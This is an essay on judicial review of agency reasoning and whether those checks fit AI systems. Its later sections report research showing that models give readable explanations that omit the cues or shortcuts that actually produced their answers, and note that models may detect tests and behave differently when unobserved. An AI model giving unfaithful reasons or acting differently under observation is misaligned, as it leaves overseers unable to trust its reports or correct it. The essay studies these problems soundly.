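Appeals judges sit in panels of three, and the gap came largely from panels whose members all shared a party. Panels of three Democratic appointees upheld liberal decisions at a rate 43 percentage points higher than conservative ones. All-Republican panels favored conservative decisions by 29 points. The difference was much smaller on mixed panels. Sunstein and Miles suggest that like-minded judges push one another towards more extreme positions, while a single judge from the other party can point out where her colleagues are departing from the law. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that judges on one-party panels vote as they would alone.

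Both groups of judges upheld more than half of the decisions they might have been expected to dislike, so party alone did not determine the outcomes. But the courts assign judges to panels at random, so whether a decision was ruled arbitrary depended partly on which judges heard the case.

The figures do not show which judges were wrong. Liberal agency decisions in those years may have been worse reasoned, in which case the Republican appointees were simply applying the law. Sunstein and Miles reply that this could excuse one group of judges but not both, and that they noticed no such pattern when they read the cases. In 2008 they thought the results might justify softening hard-look review. By 2009 they were stressing that more deference, though it would stop judges from striking down decisions for political reasons, would also let more arbitrary decisions through. Their data supported using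 mixed panels, though they expected these to be awkward to administer.

Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that judges' politics affect their votes but doubts that the study offers much evidence about hard-look review. Strauss (2008) notes in *Overseers or "The Deciders"* that labour cases outnumber environmental ones in the data by twelve to one, which leaves only about 50 environmental cases. A typical labour case concerns a single incident, such as whether a manager fired someone for organising a union. Judges ask whether substantial evidence supports the board's finding, and they rarely apply the searching review used in the seatbelt case. Softening that review would therefore change almost nothing in the cases that produced the result. The environmental cases also mix individual permits and fines with major rules.

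Strauss's criticism weakens the case for the proposed remedy more than it weakens the finding about judges. Labour cases depend mostly on facts, yet the judges still divided by party. They might divide even more over how much a saved life is worth, but the study cannot show this.

All these figures concern votes, as do the win rates that lawyers often cite, including Gersen and Vermeule's 92% for agencies in the Supreme Court. *Deference Realities* (2026) compared agencies' success in court under successive rules of deference and found no consistent link between the rule and the results.

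### One standard, many judges

Judges on the same court can reach very different results when applying the same test. Sean Rehaag examined about 23,000 refugee cases in *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations* (2012). In Canada, a failed refugee claimant needs a judge's permission before the Federal Court will hold a full hearing, and the judge is supposed to ask only whether the applicant has a fairly arguable case. Between 2005 and 2010, one judge gave permission in about 1% of applications and another in about 78%. Differences in the cases each judge received are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The judges usually gave no reasons for refusing permission, so nobody could check how they had applied the test.

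*Statistical Analysis of the Judicial Review of Refugee Cases in Australia* (2022) covers more than 6,700 applications and reports large differences in success rates between judges, but draws no firm conclusions about the causes.

Both studies measure agreement. If one judge allows most applications and another allows almost none, at least one of them is probably applying the test badly. But if all the judges had refused 99% of applications, they would have agreed almost perfectly, and many of those refusals might still have been wrong.

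### What agencies do after losing

Surprisingly little is known about how often an agency that loses in court reissues the same decision, as Justice Jackson feared in *Chenery*. Rock and Weeks write in *Getting What You Want From Administrative Law* that even specialists often do not know what happened to people who won in court. Some winners gain nothing even when the new decision is in their favour. For example, if an agency unlawfully cancels a business licence, the owner may get it back only after the business has closed.

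In the United States, Schuck and Elliott (1990) found in *To the Chevron Station* that challengers won major changes in about 40% of the cases that appeals courts sent back to federal agencies. In Australia, Creyke and McMillan (2004) found in *Judicial review outcomes* that about 60% of people who had won in court against federal agencies eventually got a favourable decision. Jackson's fear was therefore justified in many cases, but not as a general rule.

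The most detailed evidence comes from England and Wales. In *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review*, Bondy, Platt and Sunkin (2015) assembled 502 challenges that reached a final hearing between July 2010 and February 2012. The claimants' solicitors answered questionnaires about 198 cases. Claimants had won 95 of these, and in 75 of those wins they gained something tangible, such as a service, a licence or a decision the public body had been refusing to make. When a public body had to reconsider, it often decided in the claimant's favour instead of just repairing its procedure.

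Claimants also gained something in 41 of the 103 cases they lost. In one, disabled people challenged a council's plan to reduce their respite care. The court dismissed the claim, but the case had made the council reconsider, and it kept the services.

These figures come from the claimants' lawyers, who may have exaggerated what they achieved. Bondy and colleagues acknowledge this and checked some answers against public sources. They could not balance the lawyers' answers with the defendants' account, because only about a quarter of the defendants' solicitors replied, mostly about cases the public body had won. The publisher, the Public Law Project, is a charity that works to widen access to judicial review.

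A new decision can also benefit the claimant without being a better decision. If the kidney patients win in court and the health board then builds the dialysis unit, their solicitor will report a success, but the survey will not cover the 9,000 villagers who still have no doctor.

Some remands mainly cause delay. The American court that hears appeals over veterans' benefits declines to rule on the merits in 80% of the cases it sends back to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Decades of data show that this practice has greatly lengthened processing times without changing the rate at which the board grants claims.

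An agency may also do what the court asked and still keep its policy. After losing *Michigan v. EPA* because it had not considered cost, the Environmental Protection Agency reissued its power-plant rule within a year, relying on cost figures already in the record. Most of the electricity companies that had sued asked the court to leave the rule in force in the meantime, because they had already invested in the equipment. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, use this case to suggest that an agency has almost as much freedom after a remand as it had before. They also suspect that it moves faster when the sitting president supports the policy, and they offer both ideas as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

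Only one of these lines of research comes close to measuring quality. Bondy and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Platt, Sunkin and Kerman Calvo compared the legal challenges that English and Welsh councils faced with the councils' scores in official performance assessments. They found that challenges were linked to later improvement. Interviews suggested an explanation, as some officials who at first resented a ruling later conceded that it had clarified the law or made them rethink a bad practice. Still, the scores covered a council's services in general, and councils that were sued may have been under pressure to improve for other reasons.

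### Delay and avoidance

Even if review improves the decisions agencies make, it may stop them from making others, a problem lawyers call ossification. An agency that expects a hard look from the courts gathers more data and answers more objections, so each rule takes longer, and eventually the agency may stop trying to make rules. In *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, Shapiro and Murphy (2016) blame arbitrariness review for most of the burdens courts have placed on rulemaking, and argue that these burdens have impeded efforts to protect workers and the environment.

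The best-known case study is *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, about NHTSA, the agency that lost the seatbelt case. It describes how the agency shifted from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars after courts rejected some of its early rules. Judges seldom objected to recalls, because the agency only had to show that a car had a defect. But Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls did much less for safety than new standards would have. If they are right, review made the agency's decisions easier to defend but less useful. One agency's history can't show how common this is, and NHTSA had other reasons for caution, including hostile manufacturers and a public that hated the ignition interlock.

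Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for the same effect in larger numbers of rules. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, a period that begins well before hard-look review and ends after the seatbelt case. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over each. Instead, it kept issuing many rules, most of them fairly quickly, and the Yackees concluded that ossification was not a serious or widespread problem there. An earlier paper of theirs, covering many agencies from 1983 to 2006, also found little sign that extra procedures kept agencies from acting promptly.

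Pierce answered in the same year with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He argued that most rules are routine and that nobody claims courts delay those. The thesis concerns the small number of expensive and controversial rules, and an average over thousands of minor ones would hide any delays to them. His objection seems right, but it leaves the thesis hard to test, because important rules are few and differ in many ways besides their exposure to the courts. A count of published rules also misses those that an agency never started.

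These studies measure speed and volume, so they cannot show whether staff wasted an extra year or used it to find a mistake. Strauss cites William Pedersen, an Environmental Protection Agency official who thought they used it well. Pedersen wrote in 1975 that senior managers there were unwilling or unable to check the technical detail of a rule, whereas an appeals court would examine the data and test methods. The prospect of such a court gave careful employees "a lever with which to move those who do not" care about good reasoning. Strauss adds that agency staff cannot bend the science to suit the judges because they do not know which judges they will get. Pedersen was an enthusiast for hard-look review, and his account is testimony without measurements, but it describes how review could improve decisions that no court ever sees.

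### Answering for the process

Psychologists have tested a version of Pedersen's lever. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), asked volunteers to estimate probabilities. One group expected to have to explain how they reached their judgments, a second expected to answer only for accuracy, and a third did not have to answer for anything. The volunteers who answered for their process were better calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely turned out to be true closer to 70% of the time. Answering for results did not help and in some respects made judgments worse, perhaps because it added stress without suggesting a better method. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the quality of the judgments.

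Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed several decades of such experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that having to justify oneself often does no good. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards that view. Those who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments in their own defence. In some tasks, accountable people even do worse, because they try so hard to use all the information that they give weight to irrelevant details. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when the audience:

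- has views they do not know;
- wants accuracy;
- cares about the process more than any particular result;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Seidenfeld argued in 2002 that judicial review of rulemaking comes fairly close to this. An agency's staff know from the start that a court may read their explanation, and they rarely know which judges will sit. The match is weaker after a remand, because by then the agency has committed itself in public, sometimes for years, and the experiments suggest that it will mostly look for better arguments for what it has already done. The Commission in *Chenery* may be an example. The match is weaker still if staff can guess the court's politics, since they may then write what they expect the judges to like.

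Later experiments have narrowed the case for process accountability. Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) had volunteers predict an outcome from several clues. When each clue simply added to or subtracted from the total, volunteers who had to answer for their process did better than those who had to answer for their results. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another. De Langhe and colleagues think that people who expect to explain themselves work with explicit rules, which suit the simple task but don't help with the pattern recognition needed for the harder one. This gives some support to Gersen and Vermeule's warning that experts know things they cannot put into words.

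In a larger test, forecasters held accountable for their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their process. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. All three accountable groups did better than the group accountable for neither, and the results group's lead over the process group grew over the months. But the process group shared knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of people who read what they wrote.

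Forecasters can learn from their results because events eventually show whether they were right. The health board will find out how many patients died and how many villagers saw a doctor, so it could answer for its results on factual questions, such as whether the clinics really saved six lives a year. But no later event will show whether it gave the right weight to deaths and to access to a doctor, so a reviewer of that judgment can examine only the process behind it. The tournament suggests that process is the weaker check where both process and results can be reviewed. None of these experiments asked people to make a value tradeoff, so how far the results apply to one is a guess.

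### Writing the reasons down

Having to state reasons can change a preference, sometimes for the worse. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with those of trained experts (a correlation of 0.55). Among students who first had to list why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler thought these students had focused on whatever was easy to put into words and then adjusted their preferences to fit. A health board that has to give reasons could likewise focus on lives saved because that is easy to state. However, agreement with experts about jam is an odd measure of quality, and a board spends longer on its decision than the students did on theirs.

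Experiments with real judges are rarer. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), John Zhuang Liu gave judges in China a case that contained legally irrelevant information and required only some of them to write reasons. The irrelevant information had less influence on the judges who wrote reasons. This is the most direct evidence that requiring reasons improves legal decisions, at least where the law makes clear which facts should not count.

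In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case and explain their decision in writing. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling supported his position, which should have mattered. The defendant's character strongly affected the judges' decisions, while the earlier ruling had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. Every judge had to give written reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether the bias would have been worse without that requirement. But a reviewer would have looked for errors in the discussion of precedent, even though precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions.

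## Does the comparison between agencies and AI systems hold?

Agency officials, like the judges in the war-crimes experiment, can leave the real cause of a decision out of their written reasons. Courts still review those reasons, partly because nobody can directly observe how an official reached a decision. Several legal scholars want to apply similar checks to AI systems, which also produce readable reasons that are hard to verify. Critics reply that those checks depend on facts about officials and public institutions that aren't true of AI systems.

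### Two shared features

Caputo (2025) makes the comparison most directly, in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* He draws on the law on agencies to consider which decisions about governing AI people could hand over to AI systems. He argues that agencies and advanced AI systems both know more about their subject than the people who oversee them, and that both may have different aims from those people. A regulator can come to serve the industry it regulates, and an AI system can end up with aims that its developers did not intend.

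Agencies are hard to oversee because the overseer can neither check the experts' work herself nor simply trust them. Caputo thinks the procedural checks that courts use partly address this difficulty. He would likewise require AI systems to give reasons and follow an established process.

Caputo would also limit what people delegate. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be explicit when it hands over a question of major significance. Similarly, an AI company might let a model decide where to send the testers who look for dangers in its products, but demand an explanation and have a person approve any large shift. People would keep closer control over the threshold for a critical risk, or over autonomous AI in the military. He calls this analysis preliminary and admits that administrative law often does not fit the problems of governing AI.

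The two features, greater expertise and different goals, matter unequally when a model recommends three rural clinics over a dialysis unit. The model may well predict survival on dialysis better than the official can, but it is less clear that it can better judge how many deaths a region should accept in return for better access to doctors. The possibility that its goals differ from the official's is more worrying. For example, training might have left it with a slight preference for whichever option helps more people, and the official could not discover this by checking its facts, because they might all be right.

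Caputo (2025) also offers a rival comparison in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which likens models to judges. A judge extends the pattern of earlier cases to a new one, and a model does something similar with its training data. When several answers fit the pattern, both need values to choose among them. The comparison describes well how a model applies a model specification, the developer's written statement of how it should behave. It is a poor guide to reviewing a value tradeoff, because an appeal court can uphold a judgment that is right for the wrong reason, while an agency official weighing values has no right answer that could excuse bad reasoning.

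### From reasons to audits

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then have trouble following the experts' decisions. Caputo traces the trap to 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. Judges could not redo the commission's economics, so they came to check its records and procedures. A century later, while the Supreme Court was deliberating over *Chevron*, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

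Each new procedure made individual decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to understand. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies and their overseers solve this problem, but only if the law adapts to it. Federal agencies already report 3,611 uses of AI, and they class 445 of these as high-impact.

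His first proposal extends the record. An agency that relies on an AI system would have to compile a Model and System Dossier, in more detail where the stakes are higher, covering:

- what the system does, and whether a person reviews its output;
- where its data came from;
- how well it performs, overall and for different groups of people;
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found;
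- how the agency monitors it, and what has changed since the last version;
- what explanations it can produce, and their known limitations;
- who is responsible for it, and what the vendor refuses to disclose.

The second deals with updates. Suppose an agency uses a model to assess disability claims and, after it is retrained, the model relies on medical evidence instead of work history. The approval rate might stay the same, but claimants would need to argue their cases differently. Caputo would treat this as a material model change, so the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the effect it expects. Minor adjustments would not require these steps.

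The third proposal is deference to audit. A court would presume that the technical parts of an AI-assisted decision were reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored the system to a set standard and had independent auditors confirm that it had done so. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not simply by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

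Caputo considers a simpler rule, under which the agency would explain an AI-assisted decision as it explains any other. He rejects it because it invites after-the-fact rationalisation. The court would learn that the agency "can tell a good story" about the system's output, but not whether the system works. A year earlier he had recommended requiring AI systems to give reasons. His dossier still covers the explanations a system can produce, but he now also wants someone to check the evidence cited in them and test whether the factors named in them drive the system's behaviour in similar cases.

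Auditors can test a benefits system on old claims whose correct outcomes they know, but no such answers exist for the choice between clinics and dialysis. An audit could show that the model's survival estimates are usually accurate, but it could not show that the model gives access the right weight. Caputo recognises that officials may use AI for "value laundering", blaming the machine for a political choice. He would require the agency to state in the record how it set any value-laden parameter, such as the weight on each factor. That is easy if the agency has built a scoring formula like the "regional access score". A general-purpose language model has no setting labelled "access", so the official would have to state the weight in her instructions or infer it from the model's answers to many similar questions.

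Caputo also anticipates the objection that his proposal adds more procedure. He replies that an agency can reuse one audit across thousands of decisions. But he says the proposal will have failed if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the models, because the dossier will then be another layer of paperwork.

### The process around the model

Some of these ideas are older than today's language models. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, started from English law, in which courts look at the whole decision process and not only at the stated reasons. They thought researchers were putting too much effort into explaining models. Many faults lie elsewhere, for instance in an organisation's purpose in buying a system or in its designers' assumptions.

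They divide the process into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating the results. At each stage, someone should record what people decided and what the system did. A reviewer who wants to know whether a system used an irrelevant factor could look at which factors the designers selected, which data they trained it on and what information it received in the case under review. She would not need to understand how the model works.

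Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because a reviewer can miss what matters in a mass of detail, and some organisations may overwhelm reviewers with it on purpose. They also describe what they call unwitting opacity, where engineers and managers don't think to record a choice that later turns out to matter.

This framework fits a system that an organisation builds for one task. The designers of a credit-scoring model choose its inputs, so a reviewer can learn a good deal from a list of them. Nobody chose the factors that a general-purpose model uses to compare clinics with dialysis, and its training data may include a large part of the internet. For such a model, the useful records would mostly show how it was used: which version the department chose, what the official asked, which documents she supplied and what she did with the answer.

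### Law as a coach

Other scholars want to build legal methods into AI systems, so that reviewers have less to catch. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that people usually treat law as an umpire that penalises badly behaved AI, but that it could also be a coach. He divides the problem of making AI follow human aims and values into four parts: keeping the system under control, settling whom it serves, working out what that person wants and giving it ethical limits. Lawyers have long faced all four with people who act for others, such as brokers and trustees.

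Under that body of law, someone who realises her instructions could mean two things must ordinarily ask before acting. A model that followed this rule might not recommend the clinics. If told to "improve health across the region", it would first ask the official whether access to a doctor counts towards health and how much. When the law permits several choices, as it does here, one option Boeglin suggests is for the system to pass the ethical question back to the person it serves. The official would have to make the value judgment herself, though she could still leave the forecasts to the model.

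Boeglin mentions government officials' duty to give reasons only in a footnote. He calls it promising because an AI system would have to document its thinking, but notes that such systems are often black boxes. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) give the duty a larger role in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They want AI systems to comply with the content of law, borrow its methods of interpretation, and use its institutions as a blueprint. They treat reason-giving as part of that blueprint, arguing that it makes decisions more legitimate and partly compensates for the public's inability to watch its agents at work. They suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications even where people can no longer supervise them directly. They concede that current techniques for reading a model's reasons are often unreliable, and present legal alignment as a minimum that other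 safeguards would have to supplement.

### Oaths, whistleblowers and disclosure

Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, doubts that courts should extend their existing methods to AI. In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points out that courts do not rely on written reasons alone to keep officials honest. Officials swear an oath, civil-service and whistleblower protections let them speak candidly, and transparency laws such as the Freedom of Information Act discourage misrepresentation. An official who knows that her agency's stated reason is false can tell someone, and her superiors know that she can. None of these safeguards applies to a model.

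These safeguards still cover the people who use the model. The health official remains under oath, and a journalist can request her emails. But she may not know why the model preferred the clinics. The vendor may know more, but Salem notes that commercial licences often prevent the government from seeing a model's design and training data.

Salem also argues that courts accept procedural checks on people only out of necessity. An official may secretly consider a factor that Congress ruled out, such as the cost of an air-quality standard, and judges tolerate this risk because government can't do without people, although it can do without AI. This is a good reason for caution when a department replaces a competent official with a model. The argument is weaker when the model only advises, since the official would otherwise ask a consultant or a colleague, whose real motives she could not see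 either.

Salem's argument about training data goes too far. He concludes that an agency relying on a language model would "in some respect" be considering race, because such models learn from online forums that contain racist remarks. But officials have also read and heard racist remarks. A reviewer needs to know whether race changed the recommendation.

### Someone to answer for the reasons

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, thinks that reasons need a person behind them. His main example in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) is a plan by Nevada's employment department to use Google software in appeals over unemployment benefits. The software reads the hearing transcript and documents, recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supplies the analysis. A human referee then signs or revises the decision. The department expects each ruling to take five minutes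 instead of three hours. Experts fear that a tired referee will sign a ruling with a factual error, which a court will be unable to correct because it must accept the referee's findings.

More careful fact-checking would not satisfy Pasquale. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The law required a minister to consider what people had written to him about it, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he had to decide for himself what the arguments were worth. Pasquale concludes that comparing the AI to a law clerk makes no difference, because the minister could not have left that judgment to a human clerk either.

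He also thinks the clerk comparison is wrong in itself, since a model merely predicts the next word and has no experience of hardship. The point about prediction is weak, because how a model produces text does not settle how good its analysis is, and the official can judge the analysis on the page. The lack of experience may matter to a person who loses a benefit and wants someone to have understood what that means.

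Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes cases, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light. He also recognises that no minister can read everything; one Australian case involved more than 700 pages of submissions. But he wants the minister to consider the core arguments personally. An official who consulted a model would therefore still have to deliberate, but the duty in *Tickner* doesn't require her to redo the analysis. The health official would have to know what the kidney patients and the villagers want, and decide how much each claim should count. She could leave the survival estimates and staffing costs to others. If the patients later asked why she accepted four more deaths a year, she could explain her own reasons.

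### Reasons as commitments

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so giving one creates a commitment about other cases. If the health board explains that serving people with no doctor matters more than a small difference in lives saved, that reason also applies to the next region. If the board later chooses dialysis there on similar figures, the losing side can cite the earlier explanation against it. Under the *Fox* decision, an American agency would have to acknowledge the change and defend it.

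A model can give the same reason to one department on Monday, then recommend dialysis to a neighbouring department on Tuesday. It has no access to what it wrote on Monday unless someone supplies a record of that conversation. Developers also build some randomness into models' answers, as Caputo notes, so the same question can produce different replies. And a new version may replace the model.

The department can take on the commitment itself by adopting the model's reason as its own, publishing it and including it in the instructions for later cases. Caputo's rule on material changes would help, because he suggests running a fixed set of test cases before and after each update to see whether the model's reasoning has shifted. The model would still not be bound by anything it wrote, but the official would have to notice and explain any departure. This only works if she intends to follow the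 reason. If the department pastes in whatever the model wrote, it may commit itself to something it never considered.

### The price of a good explanation

Shapiro and Murphy complain that hard-look review makes agencies waste time and money on explanations that nobody can understand. They would let agencies defend their rules in court with reasons they did not give when they issued them. But the effort may be useful. *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review* (Stephenson 2006) argues that a good explanation shows a court how much the government values a policy, because an agency will only go to such trouble for something it cares about. If the court and the government tend to want similar things, a policy that the government values highly is also more likely to be one the court would accept. Judges can therefore learn something from the quality of an explanation even when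 they can't follow the science in it.

This signal disappears when a model writes the explanation. The health official could get ten polished pages in favour of the clinics within minutes, and ten more in favour of dialysis just as easily. Neither would show that anyone had worked hard on the question or cared about the answer. A reviewer used to human work may still take a thorough explanation as a sign of careful thought.

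Deference based on audits might restore a costly signal, since an agency has to pay for testing and independent auditors. But that spending would show confidence in the system generally and reveal little about any one recommendation. Because AI systems can produce reasons easily, an official can also ask for the best case for each option and compare them. Stephenson's judges lacked this advantage, since no agency would willingly provide those arguments.

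### The missing mandate

In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court left the value judgment to the Commission because Congress had given it that job. This reason for deference doesn't apply to an AI model. Its instructions come from the official and from its developer, and no legislature has passed the developer's model specification. Kolt and colleagues object that companies write these specifications with little public input, and that their principles can conflict without clear guidance on which should take priority.

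This difference gives the official more freedom than a judge has. A judge who would have preferred dialysis must still uphold a well-reasoned choice of clinics. The official can reject the model's recommendation because she disagrees with the weight it gives to access, even if its reasoning is sound, since the legislature gave that decision to her department. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, English law allows her to take advice but forbids her to hand the decision over entirely.

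She could still choose to be restrained. A department with hundreds of small grants to award might write down its goal and the factors that count, and accept any recommendation that follows them and comes with adequate reasons. It would be relying on the model as Caputo proposed in 2025, with the written goal as the intelligible principle. But the department could withdraw this permission at any time, and the public would hold it responsible for the results.

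### Running the decision again

Defenders of the comparison can reply to most of these objections that reviewers can do things to a model that they can't do to an official. Caputo calls human minds "true black boxes" and cites psychological research showing that people often misreport what influenced their own judgments. A model's reasons may be false, but courts have never been able to verify an official's reasons.

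Spamann and Klöhn could not ask one judge to forget the case and decide it again with a less sympathetic defendant, but the health official can do the equivalent with a model. She can change the name of the city, swap the order of the two options or remove the paragraph about the villagers, and run the question a hundred times each way. If the recommendation changes with the order of the options, she has found a fault that she could not have found by reading the model's reasons.

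Researchers can also study how a model's internal activity produces its output. This field, called interpretability, might one day let them check whether a model really considered an alternative that someone proposed. In the airbag case, the justices could only observe that the agency's statement did not discuss an airbag requirement. Caputo admits that the field is young, that current techniques give limited insight into large models, and that researchers dispute when the findings mean anything. For now, researchers who test how often a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer rely heavily on changing the input and watching the output.

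Such tests also have limits. An official who uses a model over the internet can't inspect its internal workings, and she can't rerun her question if the developer has replaced the version she used. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Kolt and colleagues note, and may behave differently when they are not. Tests also find only the faults that someone thinks to look for. Salem recounts how Amazon built a model to rank job applicants and found that it marked down any CV containing the word "women's". The team tried to correct the bias but eventually abandoned the project because it couldn't be sure there were no others.

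An agency decides once and defends that decision, but a model can be rerun on the same value tradeoff and may give different answers. Suppose it recommends the clinics 60 times out of 100 and dialysis the other 40, with a fluent explanation every time. The official could not treat any one of those explanations as the reason for the choice. But she would have learned that chance or small differences in wording can change the model's recommendation. She could not have learned from the health board's two-page statement whether the same is true of the board.

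## Are the reasons an AI gives the ones that produced its answer?

In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, decided that the 2020 census should ask everyone in the country whether they were citizens. His explanation was good enough to satisfy the usual test, but the Supreme Court rejected the decision because it did not believe him. Courts almost never do this, because they normally assume an agency's stated reasons are the real ones and ask only whether they are good enough. Someone reviewing an AI model's reasons cannot safely make that assumption.

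### A contrived reason

The Justice Department had asked for better citizenship data, supposedly to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in elections. The Census Bureau wanted to take the data from existing government records, but it would then have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Adding a citizenship question to the census would cut that number to 13.8 million. But it would also discourage some immigrants from replying, and the Bureau predicted a 5.1% drop in responses from noncitizen households. Ross chose to add the question. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five Supreme Court justices held that this choice was his to make, because he had considered the relevant factors and weighed the risks against the benefits.

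That would normally have settled the matter, but the trial judge had allowed the challengers to gather evidence from outside the record, including testimony from a senior Justice Department official. According to Justia's summary of the opinion, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the evidence showed that Ross had started work on the question a week after taking office, with no concern for voting rights. His staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before they turned to the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice John Roberts, now joined by the four justices who had disagreed with him about the tradeoff, concluded that the explanation seemed contrived and sent the decision back. He wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine.

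Judges rarely inquire this far into an agency's reasons. As the Federalist Society explains, they may examine officials' "mental processes" only after a strong showing of bad faith, and Roberts thought the trial judge had begun that inquiry too early. When the dispute over testimony first reached the Supreme Court in 2018, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in a separate opinion that an extraordinary accusation against another branch of government needs an extraordinary justification (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *In Re Department of Commerce*). Officials also tend to have several motives. Roberts contrasted Ross's case with the typical one, in which an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones (quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*).

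The dissenters still thought he had gone too far. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual, according to the Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019), which agrees with him. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", as WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports.

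Most of these grounds for restraint have little force when the reasons come from a model. A model is not another branch of government, and an official can test its reasons without accusing anyone of lying or holding a trial.

### A stricter demand than *Chenery*

Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, sets out three things that a government AI tool would have to do to meet the standards of the Administrative Procedure Act:

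- make decisions that fit the evidence, with no more bias than a human decision-maker would show;
- explain them in enough detail that another person or model could, at least in theory, reproduce the result;
- give explanations that match the process it actually followed.

Ping bases the requirement of a matching explanation on *Chenery*, which stops agencies from defending a decision with reasons they thought of later. The requirement is stricter than *Chenery*, which an agency satisfies if it gave the reason when it decided. Timing is a sensible test for agencies, since a reason that first appears in a lawyer's brief cannot have produced the decision. But it works poorly for the many models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. Their reasons always come early enough to pass, even though the trace may have had little effect on the answer.

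Readers can easily mistake a readable or persuasive explanation for a faithful one. An explanation is readable if the official can follow it, and persuasive if it convinces her that the answer is right. It is faithful only if it names the factors that caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers traced the internal activity of a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation was readable and persuasive, but it was not faithful because it left out the lookup table.

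An accurate explanation can also be unpersuasive. Suppose a model wrote that it recommended three rural clinics over a dialysis unit because the official had listed the clinics first. This would not convince her, but if it was true, it would be far more useful to her than a polished page about access to doctors.

Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it leaves out some computations. They argue that a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, can't be counted as faithful without further checks, but that many researchers assume it is. Of 1,000 recent papers on the technique, 21.7% relied on reasoning traces as a true account of how a model works, as did 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are estimates because an AI model classified the papers. Barez and colleagues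 would keep using traces to communicate with models and monitor them, but would want evidence that a trace is faithful before anyone based a safety argument on it.

### Planting a cue

The most common test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to B. The cue probably caused the switch.
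4. Read the model's reasons in those cases and count how often they acknowledge the cue.

This test requires neither an understanding of the model's internal workings nor the right answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that mistakes in a quiz's answer key do not affect the result, because the test checks only what influenced the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. The method could therefore work for value tradeoffs, which have no answer key.

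Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They gave models a prompt with example questions whose correct answer always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

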